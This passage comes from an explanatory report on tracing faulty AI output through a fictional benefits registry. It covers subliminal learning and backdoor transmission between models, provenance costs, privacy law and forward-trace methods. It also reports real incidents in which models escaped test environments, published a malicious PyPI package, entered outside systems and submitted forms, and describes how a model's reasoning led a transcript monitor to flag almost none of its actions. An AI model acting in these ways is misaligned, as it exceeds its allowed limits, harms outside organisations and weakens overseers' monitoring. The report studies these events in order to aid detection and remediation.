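The benefits agency would have gained little from this system if it had classed its flagging model as a trusted tool, and it probably would have done so because it had no reason to doubt the flags. It would have had to decide beforehand that a model's flag could inform a clerk but not suspend a payment on its own. A suspension might then also have required an undelivered letter and a failed visit. Even if the agency had chosen wrongly, the inherited origins would have helped after the fault was found, because the agency could have removed the authority of everything that descended from version 1.3.

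Louck acknowledges that the protection depends on correct origin labels and on confirming sources that are independent. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67 percent of the time. Two sources in the same organisation or with the same underlying data should count as one. In the registry, two address checks that use the same out-of-date list of streets would agree and both be wrong.

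### When output becomes training data

All these methods trace influence through what a model reads while it works. A model's output can also influence another model through training, and then that model's prompts may contain no trace of it. Suppose the agency trains a new summary model on summaries written by the old one. If many of the old summaries mention unconfirmed addresses, the new model may learn to mention them too often. An overseer could look for that pattern in the training data, but in subliminal learning the data contains no visible pattern.

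Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that the team had trained to behave badly also passed on some of that behaviour through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

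Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to what a registry contains. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano told to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or that contained words related to the animal. They trained students on 10,000 of the remaining examples and compared them with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a preference.

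| Teacher's animal | Increase in student's preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The effect remained when the sentences contradicted the preference. When a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased negative sentences about them, including one calling them "vicious bullies", its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Checking whether each sentence was accurate and harmless would not have revealed the problem. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and a preference for dolphins is much simpler than a tendency to misjudge benefit claims.

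The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined LoRA, a common and cheap training method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is a matrix of original weights, *B* and *A* are the small matrices that training adjusts, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

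The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) matched the one from training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and concluded that it is a fragile way to transmit behaviour.

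Transmission could still occur in a registry. Organisations often use LoRA because it is cheap, and a summary model usually has the same system prompt in training and in use, which favours transmission. OpenAI does not publish details of how its training service works, so it is unclear whether the results for GPT-4.1 nano depend on LoRA.

Later experiments found transmission in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to students in all eight new training tasks the researchers tried. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students became better at counting letters and acquired a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and a tendency to hack when working as agents. The researchers also found the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

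Influence can pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned from its own answers, and a judge model only scored them. The judge's preference still reached the student, although the researchers did not detect this transfer when they built the judge on a different model. A list of training documents would not show this influence, because the judge contributed only scores.

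Testing the student only for the teacher's known fault may miss related faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 colour preferences and found strong transfer between similar ones, so a teacher's preference for one colour could appear in a student as a preference for a related colour. If the same holds for more serious traits, an overseer would also need to test for faults similar to the original.

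The hidden signal may eventually be detectable. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared gradients, the changes that training data would make to a model's weights, with the directions inside the teacher that they had used to create its bias. The two were correlated, which could help to audit a dataset. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance, but the traits in those tests were animal preferences.

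Until such methods work on more serious faults, a record of where training data came from is a better guide than the data's content. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data. The benefits agency could record each training run as an activity, listing the dataset version, the training method, the model that wrote each example and any model that scored the student's answers. If a teacher or judge later proved faulty, the agency could list every model trained with its help, though removing its influence from those models would be harder than finding them.

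Everything such a student writes may be influenced, so all 1,000,000 summaries could go back on the list. Recording each teacher's and student's base model would help the agency decide which students to test first. Most evidence of subliminal learning comes from teachers and students with the same base model, while Gisler and colleagues describe the results across different models as mixed. The agency should therefore start with students that share their teacher's base model, without assuming that the others are unaffected.

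## What tracing costs in time, storage and privacy

The benefits agency can trace a flag on day 95 only if its systems have recorded their inputs since day 1, so it has to record lineage before it knows whether it will need it. Recording slows down each write, the records take up storage, and searching them takes time. Staff have to build the system and review the results. Claimants lose some privacy, because lineage is another set of data about them.

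### Published measurements

Researchers have measured these costs at several levels of detail. *ProvSQL* (2025) and *Smoke* (2018) present systems that track individual rows through database queries. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) presents CamFlow, which records what every program on a Linux computer does with files and network connections.

Other tools record the steps of scientific workflows. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (Souza, Skluzacek and colleagues, 2023) introduced Flowcept, which PROV-AGENT later extended. *ProvLight* (2023) compares three such tools, and *HyProv* (2025) presents a newer one. For AI agents, Ouyang and Hou timed the operations of MemLineage, and Aryan and Ekaputra timed searches of a coding agent's history in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*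 (2026).

| Level | System | Test | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database rows | ProvSQL (2025) | Benchmark queries on 1 to 10 GB, against PostgreSQL without tracking | Under 4 times as long at worst; one query ran out of memory above 2 GB | Storage |
| Database rows | Smoke (2018) | Four benchmark queries on about 1 GB, against the same engine without capture | At most 22% longer | Long-term storage on disk |
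| Whole computer | CamFlow (2017) | Downloading one web page, against capture turned off | 12.45 kB of provenance, against less than 1 kB | Delay |
| Workflow | Flowcept (2023) | Up to 100,000 tasks on 1,680 processor cores | "Near-zero" overhead | Prompts and responses, which PROV-AGENT added later |
| Workflow | ProvLight and two other tools (2023) | Tasks of 0.5 to 5 seconds on cloud servers | 0.11% to 1.71% overhead | Shorter tasks |
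| Workflow | HyProv (2025) | Five runs of a large artificial workflow, with no baseline | 0.06 processor cores on average and 1.46 GiB of memory | Delay to the workflow |
| Agent memory | MemLineage (2026) | Single operations on one processor core, with no baseline | 0.21 ms to write an entry, 0.72 ms to check eight | Calls to a judge model, simultaneous users |
| Agent history | Aryan and Ekaputra (2026) | Three kinds of search on very small graphs, with no baseline | 13 to 31 ms | Larger graphs, the cost of recording |

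The results from 2017 to 2023 still show which designs are slow, but their exact figures are too old for an agency to plan around. Readers also can't use the table to rank the tools, because each test used a different workload.

### Delay when a system writes a record

A delay that is a small percentage of one task can be a large percentage of a shorter one. The slowest tool in the *ProvLight* comparison added 1.71 percent, or about 9 milliseconds, to a half-second task. The same delay would almost double the time taken by a hypothetical 10-millisecond payment decision. But the payments system processes claims in a batch at night, and the delay would add only about 45 seconds to a batch of 5,000. It would matter more if a clerk or claimant were waiting for each answer.

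Where the software stores the links can matter more than how many it records. On a simple query that grouped rows, Smoke's method added 70 percent to the running time on average. Sending each link to a separate database made the same kind of query up to 250 times slower. ProvSQL's developers first kept the provenance in an ordinary table in the same database, but simultaneous queries interfered with one another. They later moved it to separate files that a single process manages.

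The payments system could avoid most of this delay by collecting the links in memory and writing them in one batch. It should save each decision and its read set in one transaction, so a crash cannot leave a decision without its lineage.

Tracking totals and averages takes a lot of computing resources because each result depends on many rows. The query that made ProvSQL run out of memory calculated eight totals and averages on the benchmark's largest table. The agency could leave row tracking off for statistical reports and keep it on for decisions about individuals, which usually depend on only a few rows.

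Ouyang and Hou compare MemLineage's delays with a typical call to a large language model, which takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The comparison is fair if the software gives every parent a weight of 1. If it uses a judge model to weigh the parents, each write needs an extra call, which the measurements exclude. A judge call of 100 milliseconds would make the write take almost 500 times as long.

Their timings also show a problem with larger logs. Generating a proof that an entry is in the log took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 with 256, so the time grew slightly faster than the log. If the growth were logarithmic, as Ouyang and Hou describe it, the time would only have doubled. If the time kept growing in proportion to the log, one proof in a log of 300,000 entries would take about 0.35 seconds. The tree allows much faster proofs, since each needs only about 19 hashes at that size.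 The agency should therefore test how quickly any software generates proofs before buying it.

### Extra model calls

Some designs use extra model calls to check which records justify a decision. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this with a system called MATRIX, running five invented office scenarios three times each. A direct pipeline searched for relevant policies and then chose an action, citing the policies it relied on. The governed versions added a separate call to judge which policies applied.

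| Pipeline | Calls, including shared planning | Ratio to direct | Runs that cited a policy that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | 1.00 | 6 of 15 |
| Extra check when the case called for one | 36 | 1.20 | 0 of 15 |
| Extra check on every case | 41 | 1.37 | 2 of 15 |

All three pipelines used the same 15 planning calls. Excluding these calls raises the ratios to 1.40 and 1.73. Every pipeline chose the expected action in all 15 runs, so the extra calls improved only the recorded reasons. Checking every case gave worse citations than checking selectively, although the test is too small to show that this would happen elsewhere.

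At the same rates, 300,000 decisions would need 120,000 to 220,000 extra calls. Salas warns that these counts do not measure tokens (the units of text that models process), delay or money. A call that reads ten policies can require far more of each than one that reads a single sentence. The calls gather evidence of support, which the agency doesn't need in order to find out which decisions read a flag.

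### Storage

The main choice for the invented registry is whether to store references to a decision's inputs or the inputs themselves. If each reference to a particular version of a row or field takes 50 bytes, 1 kB holds about 20 of them. Storing 1 kB for each of the 300,000 decisions takes 0.3 GB. If language models made the decisions and the agency stored a 40 kB prompt for each, it would need 12 GB. A SHA-256 hash and a digital signature for every decision would add only about 0.03 GB.

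The references are enough for a forward trace. The larger store also allows counterfactual replay if the model is still available. The references may be enough to replay a decision made by a fixed query if the registry keeps the old versions of the rows.

Neither store is large by current standards, since 12 GB fits on a phone. The summaries need more space than the decisions. If the summary model processes all 1,000,000 records once, with a 40 kB prompt for each, the prompts take 40 GB. Much of each prompt may be the same standing instructions, which the agency could store once. If those instructions took up 35 kB of each prompt, the rest would total 5 GB.

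*Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (2013) notes that provenance in some cases takes up more space than the inputs and outputs it describes combined. The same could easily happen here, because a suspension may be a single line in a table while its references take 1 kB.

Recording everything a computer does would take more space than storing the references. At CamFlow's 12.45 kB per download, 300,000 equally simple operations would produce about 3.7 GB, 12 times as much. The records would show which files and connections a program used, but not which rows of the registry it read. Leaving out directories and permission checks reduced CamFlow's output by only 20 percent.

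File format made a bigger difference. CamFlow wrote its records in PROV-JSON, a text version of PROV, and colleagues of its developers compressed the equivalent graph to 8 percent of the PROV-JSON size. The agency could therefore store its lineage in a compact form and convert it to PROV only when another organisation asks for it.

### Delay when an overseer searches

Smoke could usually find the rows behind a result in about 1 millisecond, even in a table of 10 million rows, because it had built an index while running the original query. Scanning the table for the same answer was up to 100,000 times slower.

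Preparing for faster searches makes recording slower. In one test, Smoke organised its index in advance for filters the user was expected to apply. This kept later searches under 150 milliseconds but raised the recording overhead from 22 to 165 percent. Smoke was designed for charts that respond immediately when clicked. The benefits agency needs fast recording more than fast searches, because it records thousands of decisions a day and may search for a faulty model's effects only once in several years.

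Even a slow search would probably be fast enough. Aryan and Ekaputra timed a search for later actions that used the same file, which resembles one step of a forward trace. It took a median of 13 milliseconds, but their largest graph was only 157 kB. The registry's references would be about 1,900 times as large. If search time grew in proportion to size, as *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* suggests, one step would take about 25 seconds. Searching for 2,000 flags one at a time would take about 14 hours, and searching for them together should take much less.

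Calculating probabilities could be harder than recording provenance. ProvSQL recorded provenance for all 29 benchmark queries on 1 GB of data, but ran out of memory on three when it also had to calculate how likely each result was. An agency that wants to rank suspensions by how likely they are to be justified should test this calculation on its own queries before a fault occurs.

### Staff work

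There is less evidence on staff time. Salas did not measure how much time human review takes, and Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested whether their explanations help developers find errors faster.

Setting up tracing may require staff to adapt existing queries. Only 6 of the 22 queries in a standard benchmark ran unchanged in ProvSQL, which does not support all of SQL. The payments, renewals and summary systems would also each need code to produce read sets, and their owners would have to maintain it.

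The less precise the lineage, the more staff have to review after a fault. Suppose checking one summary takes five minutes. If each person had a separate prompt, checking the 2,000 or so labelled summaries would take about 170 hours. With 50 people in each prompt, label creep would raise the number to about 95,000 and the time to about 7,900 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Storing more detailed lineage would cost very little by comparison.

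### What lineage reveals about people

The read set for the suspension of claimant 48,213 contains no address or bank details, but it shows that the payments system read her record on day 31. If every organisation using the registry kept read sets, the combined lineage might show that a fraud investigator or a domestic violence shelter had also looked her up. Someone with access to the lineage could learn this without opening her record.

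Lineage also shows which clerk looked at which claimant. This can expose a clerk who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, but it creates a detailed record of employees' work. An overseer who can follow lineage through every department has more of this information than anyone else. The agency could limit that access by allowing searches from a model version but not from a named person, and by logging every search.

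The prompts that make replay possible are more sensitive because they contain copies of people's records. If claimant 48,213 corrects her address, the old one remains in each prompt that included it, as does the false flag. The agency has to make sure nobody mistakes the archive for current information.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits both kinds of record. Organisations may keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and in identifiable form only for as long as they need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased in some circumstances. Exceptions cover legal duties, official tasks and legal claims, so a benefits agency can often keep the record of a decision it might have to defend. Keeping every prompt indefinitely in case a model later proves faulty would be harder to justify.

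Append-only logs conflict with erasure by design, because a lawful deletion breaks a hash chain just as tampering does. In MemLineage, deleting an entry adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for deletion, while the original hash stays in the log. That hash covers only the identifier and the signature, so the agency could erase the text from its separate store without breaking the log. But nobody could check the signature without the original text, and the log would still show that the entry had existed.

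Lineage can also help an organisation follow data protection law. CamFlow's developers describe a program that checks the stream of provenance for prohibited uses of personal data and reportedly uses about 5 percent of processor time. The complete record stays available as evidence, which helps investigators but adds to the personal data the organisation holds.

### Hashes, keys and deletion dates

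Storing hashes instead of content keeps names and addresses out of the log. The software can add a secret value before hashing so that outsiders cannot guess the data. Even then, the agency could link the hashes to people, so under the GDPR it would generally have to treat them as personal data.

Random identifiers are safer because they are not calculated from the person's data. ProvSQL identifies its original rows with random 128-bit numbers. If the agency kept a separate list linking these numbers to people, it could delete a person's line and leave the lineage intact. The pattern of events might still identify someone, for example if only one person had a payment suspended on day 31 and a licence renewed on day 45.

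Neither hashes nor random identifiers allow a replay if the agency has deleted the content. Redaction also limits replay. Aryan and Ekaputra's coding agent records that it removed a sensitive value, but not the value itself, so a later run could not use the same input.

Encryption with a separate key for each person keeps replay possible for longer. The agency would encrypt the prompts about claimant 48,213 with her key and destroy the key when it had to erase them. This would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 MB, but the method has several weaknesses:

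- If someone has copied the key, destroying the agency's version does not erase the data.
- The agency needs backups of the keys in case it loses them, and has to destroy those too.
- If a prompt covers 50 people, the agency has to encrypt each person's part separately, or erasing one person's data makes the other 49 parts unreadable.
- References, dates and summaries outside the encrypted store remain readable.
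- Encrypted copies stay secret only as long as nobody can break the encryption.

Destroying the key also destroys evidence that the claimant might need. If she asked for erasure and the agency later found that the flag was false, it could no longer replay her suspension to check whether the flag caused it. The agency should explain this before it accepts her request.

A retention limit deletes data automatically after a set period, and the agency can choose different periods for references and prompts. At the registry's current rate, five years of references would take about 6 GB, and one year of prompts would take about 49 GB. The references are also less revealing, so the agency has more reason to keep them longer.

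Under the shorter limit, the agency might have deleted the prompts from day 31 before it discovered the fault. The references would still lead from the flag to the suspension, but the agency would have to review the case by hand or reverse the suspension without a replay. It also needs a way to pause deletion as soon as someone suspects a fault.

The agency could keep prompts only for decisions that had read a flag or something derived from one. With 300 such decisions, storage would fall from 12 GB to 12 MB. But the agency would have to know in advance which model might be faulty, and it would have no prompts for people whom the model should have flagged but didn't. Keeping prompts for a random 5 percent of the other decisions would partly fill that gap. This sample would take about 0.6 GB and let the agency estimate how often a missing flag changed a decision, although it could replay decisions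 only for people in the sample.

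## Finding the affected records after a fault is discovered

Suppose the benefits agency learns on day 95 that its address checker has been reporting mismatches that do not exist. The flags have labels, and the agency has kept a read set for every decision. It has to work out which versions and dates are suspect, list what those versions wrote, trace forward from those entries, stop other systems from using them, and write down which records nobody could search. It should stop that use as early as it can, without waiting for the trace to finish.

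### From the fault to a list

The agency should start its search from the first day the suspect version ran, not the day someone noticed the fault. It should move that date later only if it has evidence that the fault began later, for example from running the old version on addresses it knows are correct. The search should also extend past the model's last flag, because other systems can read a flag for as long as it stays on file. If the model raised its last flag on day 90 but payments and renewals kept running through day 95, the agency would have another 16,700 or so decisions to search.

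Narrowing the fault to one version helps less than you would expect from the number of flags. In the invented registry, version 1.3 produced about 667 of the 2,000 flags, or a third. These were the earliest flags, so other systems had the longest time to read them. If decisions followed each flag at a steady rate from the day it appeared, about 55 percent of those decisions would have followed flags from version 1.3.

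With these labels, a simple query finds everything the suspect version wrote. The agency should include entries the model changed or cleared as well as those it created. The model can also fail to raise a flag, and no label exists for that. To find those cases, the agency has to list the records the model checked.

Each day of delay affects more decisions than the last because flags accumulate. Field-level lineage, covered below, links 2,600 decisions to the flags over 90 days, an average of 29 a day. The number of flags on file grew steadily, so by day 90 the daily figure would be about 58. Within minutes, the agency can mark all 2,000 flags as withdrawn and set the payments and renewals systems to ignore them. It should also stop the summary model from reading them, or the model will keep producing summaries that need correcting. The agency must also suspend automatic deletion, which could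 destroy prompts it needs.

### The forward trace

The trace itself is a standard graph search, which a short program can run from all the faulty entries at once.

```
found = the faulty entries
queue = the faulty entries
links = empty
gaps  = empty

while queue is not empty:
    item = remove the first entry from queue
    if some readers of item kept no records:
        add item to gaps
    for each activity that read item:
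        for each output of activity:
            add (item, output) to links
            if output is not in found:
                add output to found
                add output to queue

return found, links, gaps
```

For claimant 48,213, `found` ends up holding the flag, the summary and the suspension. If no later activity read the suspension, that branch ends.

Summaries complicate the search because the language model writes them back into the registry and may read them again. Suppose it wrote a second summary on day 50, using the first as an input. If each version has its own identifier, the search moves from the first summary to the second. If both share one identifier, the summary appears to be its own source, and a program without a check for repeats would loop forever. The check against `found` prevents this by letting each item enter the queue only once.

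A shared identifier still causes errors. The search can't distinguish decisions that used the summary before the flag existed from those that used it afterwards, so it returns both. The agency can remove some of the false matches by comparing dates.

The program adds each link before it checks whether it has already found the output. If the payments system read both the flag and the summary, the program therefore lists the suspension once but keeps both routes to it. The agency needs both routes to test whether the suspension would have happened anyway.

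The third result, `gaps`, is easy to neglect. For each gap, the agency should record the system, the dates, the reason and who might be able to help.

| Reader | Why the search stops | Who might continue it |
|---|---|---|
| Housing association | It works from its own copy of the registry | The association's data staff |
| Debt advice office | A clerk sent it a spreadsheet of summaries | The clerk, if the email still exists |
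| Caseworkers | They may have retyped what they saw on screen | Probably nobody |

People whose records went to the housing association belong in a separate category from people whose records no other system read. If the agency marks both groups "not affected", it will tell some people, without having checked, that the fault did not affect them.

### How granularity changes the result

The size of the list depends heavily on what the lineage tracks. The table shows what the same trace would return for the invented registry at three levels of detail. The review times assume that a clerk spends five minutes on each decision.

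| Lineage | A decision is suspect if it read | Decisions | Share of all | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Any of the registry's tables that held flags or summaries | 300,000 | 100% | 25,000 hours |
| Row | The record of a flagged person, after the flag | 3,500 | 1.2% | 290 hours |
| Field | A flag, or a summary made from one | 2,600 | 0.9% | 220 hours |

Table-level lineage cannot narrow the search here, because every decision read the same tables. Tracking rows rules out 296,500 decisions. Tracking fields rules out another 900, in which a system read a flagged person's record but used only unaffected fields, such as the licence category.

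All these figures are well above the 300 or so decisions that would have followed a flag if decisions were spread evenly across the population. In this version of the example, flagged people receive far more decisions than average because many of them have open claims. An agency that planned its response using the average would have set aside about a ninth of the staff time it needed.

Tracing by field instead of by row saves only about 75 hours of work, but it could also spare the 900 people behind those decisions, or somewhat fewer if some had more than one, a letter about a possible mistake and a delay to their next payment. However, a field-level trace can miss affected records in more ways. If the renewals system used a score that an unrecorded script had calculated from the flag, only the row-level trace would include that renewal.

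The agency can check for this by examining a random sample of the 900. If it looks closely at 100 and finds no route from a flag in any of them, it can be 95 percent confident that the share with a hidden route is below about 3 percent, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. That still allows for up to about 27 missed decisions.

An agency without any lineage could do better than the table-level result by matching claimant numbers to list every decision about a flagged person that came after the flag. Most decisions in the registry concern one person, so this list would probably be close to the row-level one. It would miss decisions about somebody else, such as a husband whose claim depends on his wife's address, and any decision that an outside system made from a copy.

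### Searching millions of transcripts

Claimant numbers work because the agency knows which records are faulty. A developer may have to search before it knows whether there is a fault, as Anthropic did in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents by the following day. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

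The search was fast, but it missed the January incident. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found the transcripts that the search had missed. The error was in deciding what to search, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have corrected it.

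The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of agents working under other agents. Claude read the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is only limited evidence that the search is thorough. If a search has probability *p* of catching any one incident, and the chances are independent, it catches all four with probability *p*⁴. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41 percent of the time, and one that misses half would do so 6 percent of the time. All four incidents also came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

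Searching for records that resemble a known case can easily miss other affected records. In the package incident described below, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model in the January incident never did. In 87 percent of its reasoning, it instead treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. A search for mentions of simulations would have found the package incident but missed the January one.

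The model's reasoning can also mislead the software that reads it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the package incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The test did not cover the 481-million search, but it suggests that anyone using a model to search transcripts should run at least one pass without the reasoning. In another incident, however, the monitor flagged the transcript only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning, so the agency should also run a pass with the reasoning included.

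"No others as severe" also does not rule out milder cases. On 9 October, a month after reporting the results of the wider search, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including forms that Claude should not have submitted. It considers these actions significantly less severe. But a false entry in a form may matter more to the owner of a registry than a break-in somewhere else, so the severity threshold for a search should depend on who needs the answer.

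The Next Web points out that a company has to report an incident only once it knows about it, and that this search shows how much work it can take to find out. Because a company that searches less has less to report, regulators have a reason to require the search as well as the report.

An agency can estimate how much it has missed by searching twice with different methods. Suppose it looks for affected cases at the invented housing association. Access logs lead to 120 cases, and a search for wording similar to the summaries leads to 90, of which 60 are also in the first group. The second search therefore found half of what the first one had found. If it found half of everything, the total is

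120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

The two searches found 150 different cases between them, so about 30 are probably missing. This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the easy cases, as seems likely here, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

### A software package that ran on 15 systems

Different organisations can hold different facts about the same faulty entry, as happened in the package incident. On 18 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python software index, during a test that was meant to be sealed off from the internet. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, including a security company's scanner.

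Anthropic, PyPI and the organisations that installed the package each had part of the answer.

| Question | Anthropic | PyPI's public records | An organisation that installed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produced the package? | Claude Mythos 5, in a particular test run | An account with an invented name | The same account name |
| When was it available? | For about an hour | Creation and quarantine times | When its own system installed it |
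| Who installed it? | 15 systems | Number of downloads per day | Only itself |
| What happened afterwards? | Whatever the transcript recorded | Nothing | Events on its own systems, if it kept logs |

PyPI's records were the first to be useful. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) shows that anyone could consult them. According to the public change log, the project was created at 11:27 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, was published at 11:43. So people who did not know where the package came from had identified it as malicious about a quarter of an hour after it appeared.

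Connecting the package to its author took far longer. Anthropic found the incident in its transcripts on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, nine days after the upload. It also gave PyPI details that would identify the package. Claude had entered the systems of three organisations across all the incidents, and the two that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic's July report did not name the package, and OSV added the attribution to its entry on 9 September, 53 days after the upload.

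In the meantime, outsiders had to guess. Corgea, a security vendor, named `anthropickit` as the strongest public candidate, but the package was actually `mlflow-ui`. Another researcher, known as Boyd, identified it, and Hakan checked this against the public logs. A company that had followed Corgea's suggestion would have searched its systems for `anthropickit`, found nothing and perhaps stopped looking.

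The accounts still differ on details that a trace depends on. Anthropic says the package was available for roughly one hour, while the log that Hakan consulted shows it was quarantined within 18 minutes. Anthropic counts 15 systems, while public statistics show 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard tool for installing Python software. Both counts could be right, because one system may download a package more than once. The pip figure also leaves out downloads through other tools. An overseer should search the longer period and not assume that either count includes every system that read the package.

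Even the reason for the removal is uncertain. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems, whereas Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering the package and warning others. Perhaps he reported it and PyPI's software then removed it. The difference matters because an index that depends on an alert volunteer may respond more slowly if the next incident happens at night.

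Secondary records can introduce errors of their own. AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, dates the incidents to 30 July but notes that this is the date of first public disclosure. Someone who missed the note and searched from that date would start 12 days after the package had appeared and disappeared.

The damage was probably limited because, Anthropic believes, all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. An ordinary company could check whether it had installed the package if it used a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package a project installs. PyPI (2026) warns in a report on a different incident that without a lock file, a project can receive new code each time someone runs the installation command. A lock file is in effect a read set for software, so once someone publishes the package's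 name, a company can search its own records without telling anyone else what it uses.

### Watermarks and text detectors

If a label is missing, an overseer might hope to recognise a model's writing from the text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer adds while the model writes. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the model leans towards the green ones. Someone with the key counts the green words. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, a text of *T* words with *G* green ones has the score

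*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

About 1 in 30,000 human texts would score above 4 by chance. A 60-word case summary would need at least 46 green words to score that high. A text of *T* words scores √*T* if every word is green, so a text shorter than 16 words, such as "Address mismatch", cannot reach 4.

A developer that used a different watermark key for each version could tell text written by version 1.3 from text written by version 1.4, which would be very useful to an overseer. But the developer has to add the watermark before anything goes wrong, and rewriting the text removes much of it. When the summary model turns a flag into a sentence, any watermark in that sentence comes from the summary model.

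Detectors that work without a key look for features typical of AI writing, and they have improved a great deal. OpenAI's 2023 detector recognised only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and the company withdrew it within months. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago compared four detectors and found that the best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero and could keep false alarms below 0.5 percent. Models have changed since then, so an agency should test a detector on text from its own systems.

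Suppose the invented agency has 200,000 notes under caseworkers' names, and 2,000 of them contain text pasted from a summary. A detector with OpenAI's 2023 error rates would find 520 of these and wrongly flag about 17,800 others. A detector that found 95 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, would find 1,900 and wrongly flag 990, which is a manageable list. It would still miss notes by caseworkers who read a summary and wrote "address unconfirmed" in their own words.

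A perfect detector of machine-written text would pick out all 1,000,000 summaries in the registry, though nearly all of them have nothing to do with a flag. Neither kind of error rate therefore measures how well a detector finds the summaries connected to a flag, which is what the agency most needs to know. A detector is useful on text that is supposed to be human-written, where it can help find gaps in the lineage. The agency would then have to look for the source by other means.

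### The Dutch fraud register

The Dutch tax authority had to look for the effects of a shared list after using it for years. From 2013 until February 2020, its staff recorded suspicions of fraud in a register called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, or fraud signalling facility). The register listed about 270,000 people, many without good reason. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million after finding that the register had no legal basis, contained incorrect and outdated information, and lacked adequate security.

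The register still existed, so it was fairly easy to establish who was on it, and the tax authority could write to those people. Reviewers could also identify the kinds of harm a listing could lead to, such as extra checks or the refusal of a payment plan for a debt. It was much harder to establish what the listing had done to a particular person. A refusal might follow from the register, from the person's debts or from both. Staff who consulted the register did not reliably leave a record connecting it to their decisions, so reviewers did not have the read sets for those decisions.

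Entries in the FSV register came from tips, other government bodies and officials' own suspicions. Automated scoring also played a part. Selection rules picked out tax returns for closer checks, and staff entered some of those taxpayers in the register. Separately, the benefits office scored applications with a model that had learned from past cases and used nationality as an input. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why a score was high.

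A reviewer would need to know the origin of each entry, including the rule or model that first flagged the person, to measure how much scoring contributed to the register. Once an official records a suspicion in a register under his own name, an entry that began with a score looks the same as one that began with a neighbour's tip.

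## Testing which decisions the faulty output changed

Using the forward trace, the benefits agency identified 2,600 decisions that the faulty output may have influenced. To find which would have turned out differently without a flag, the agency can use counterfactual replay, rerunning each decision with the same rules, software version and other inputs but with the suspect input removed or corrected.

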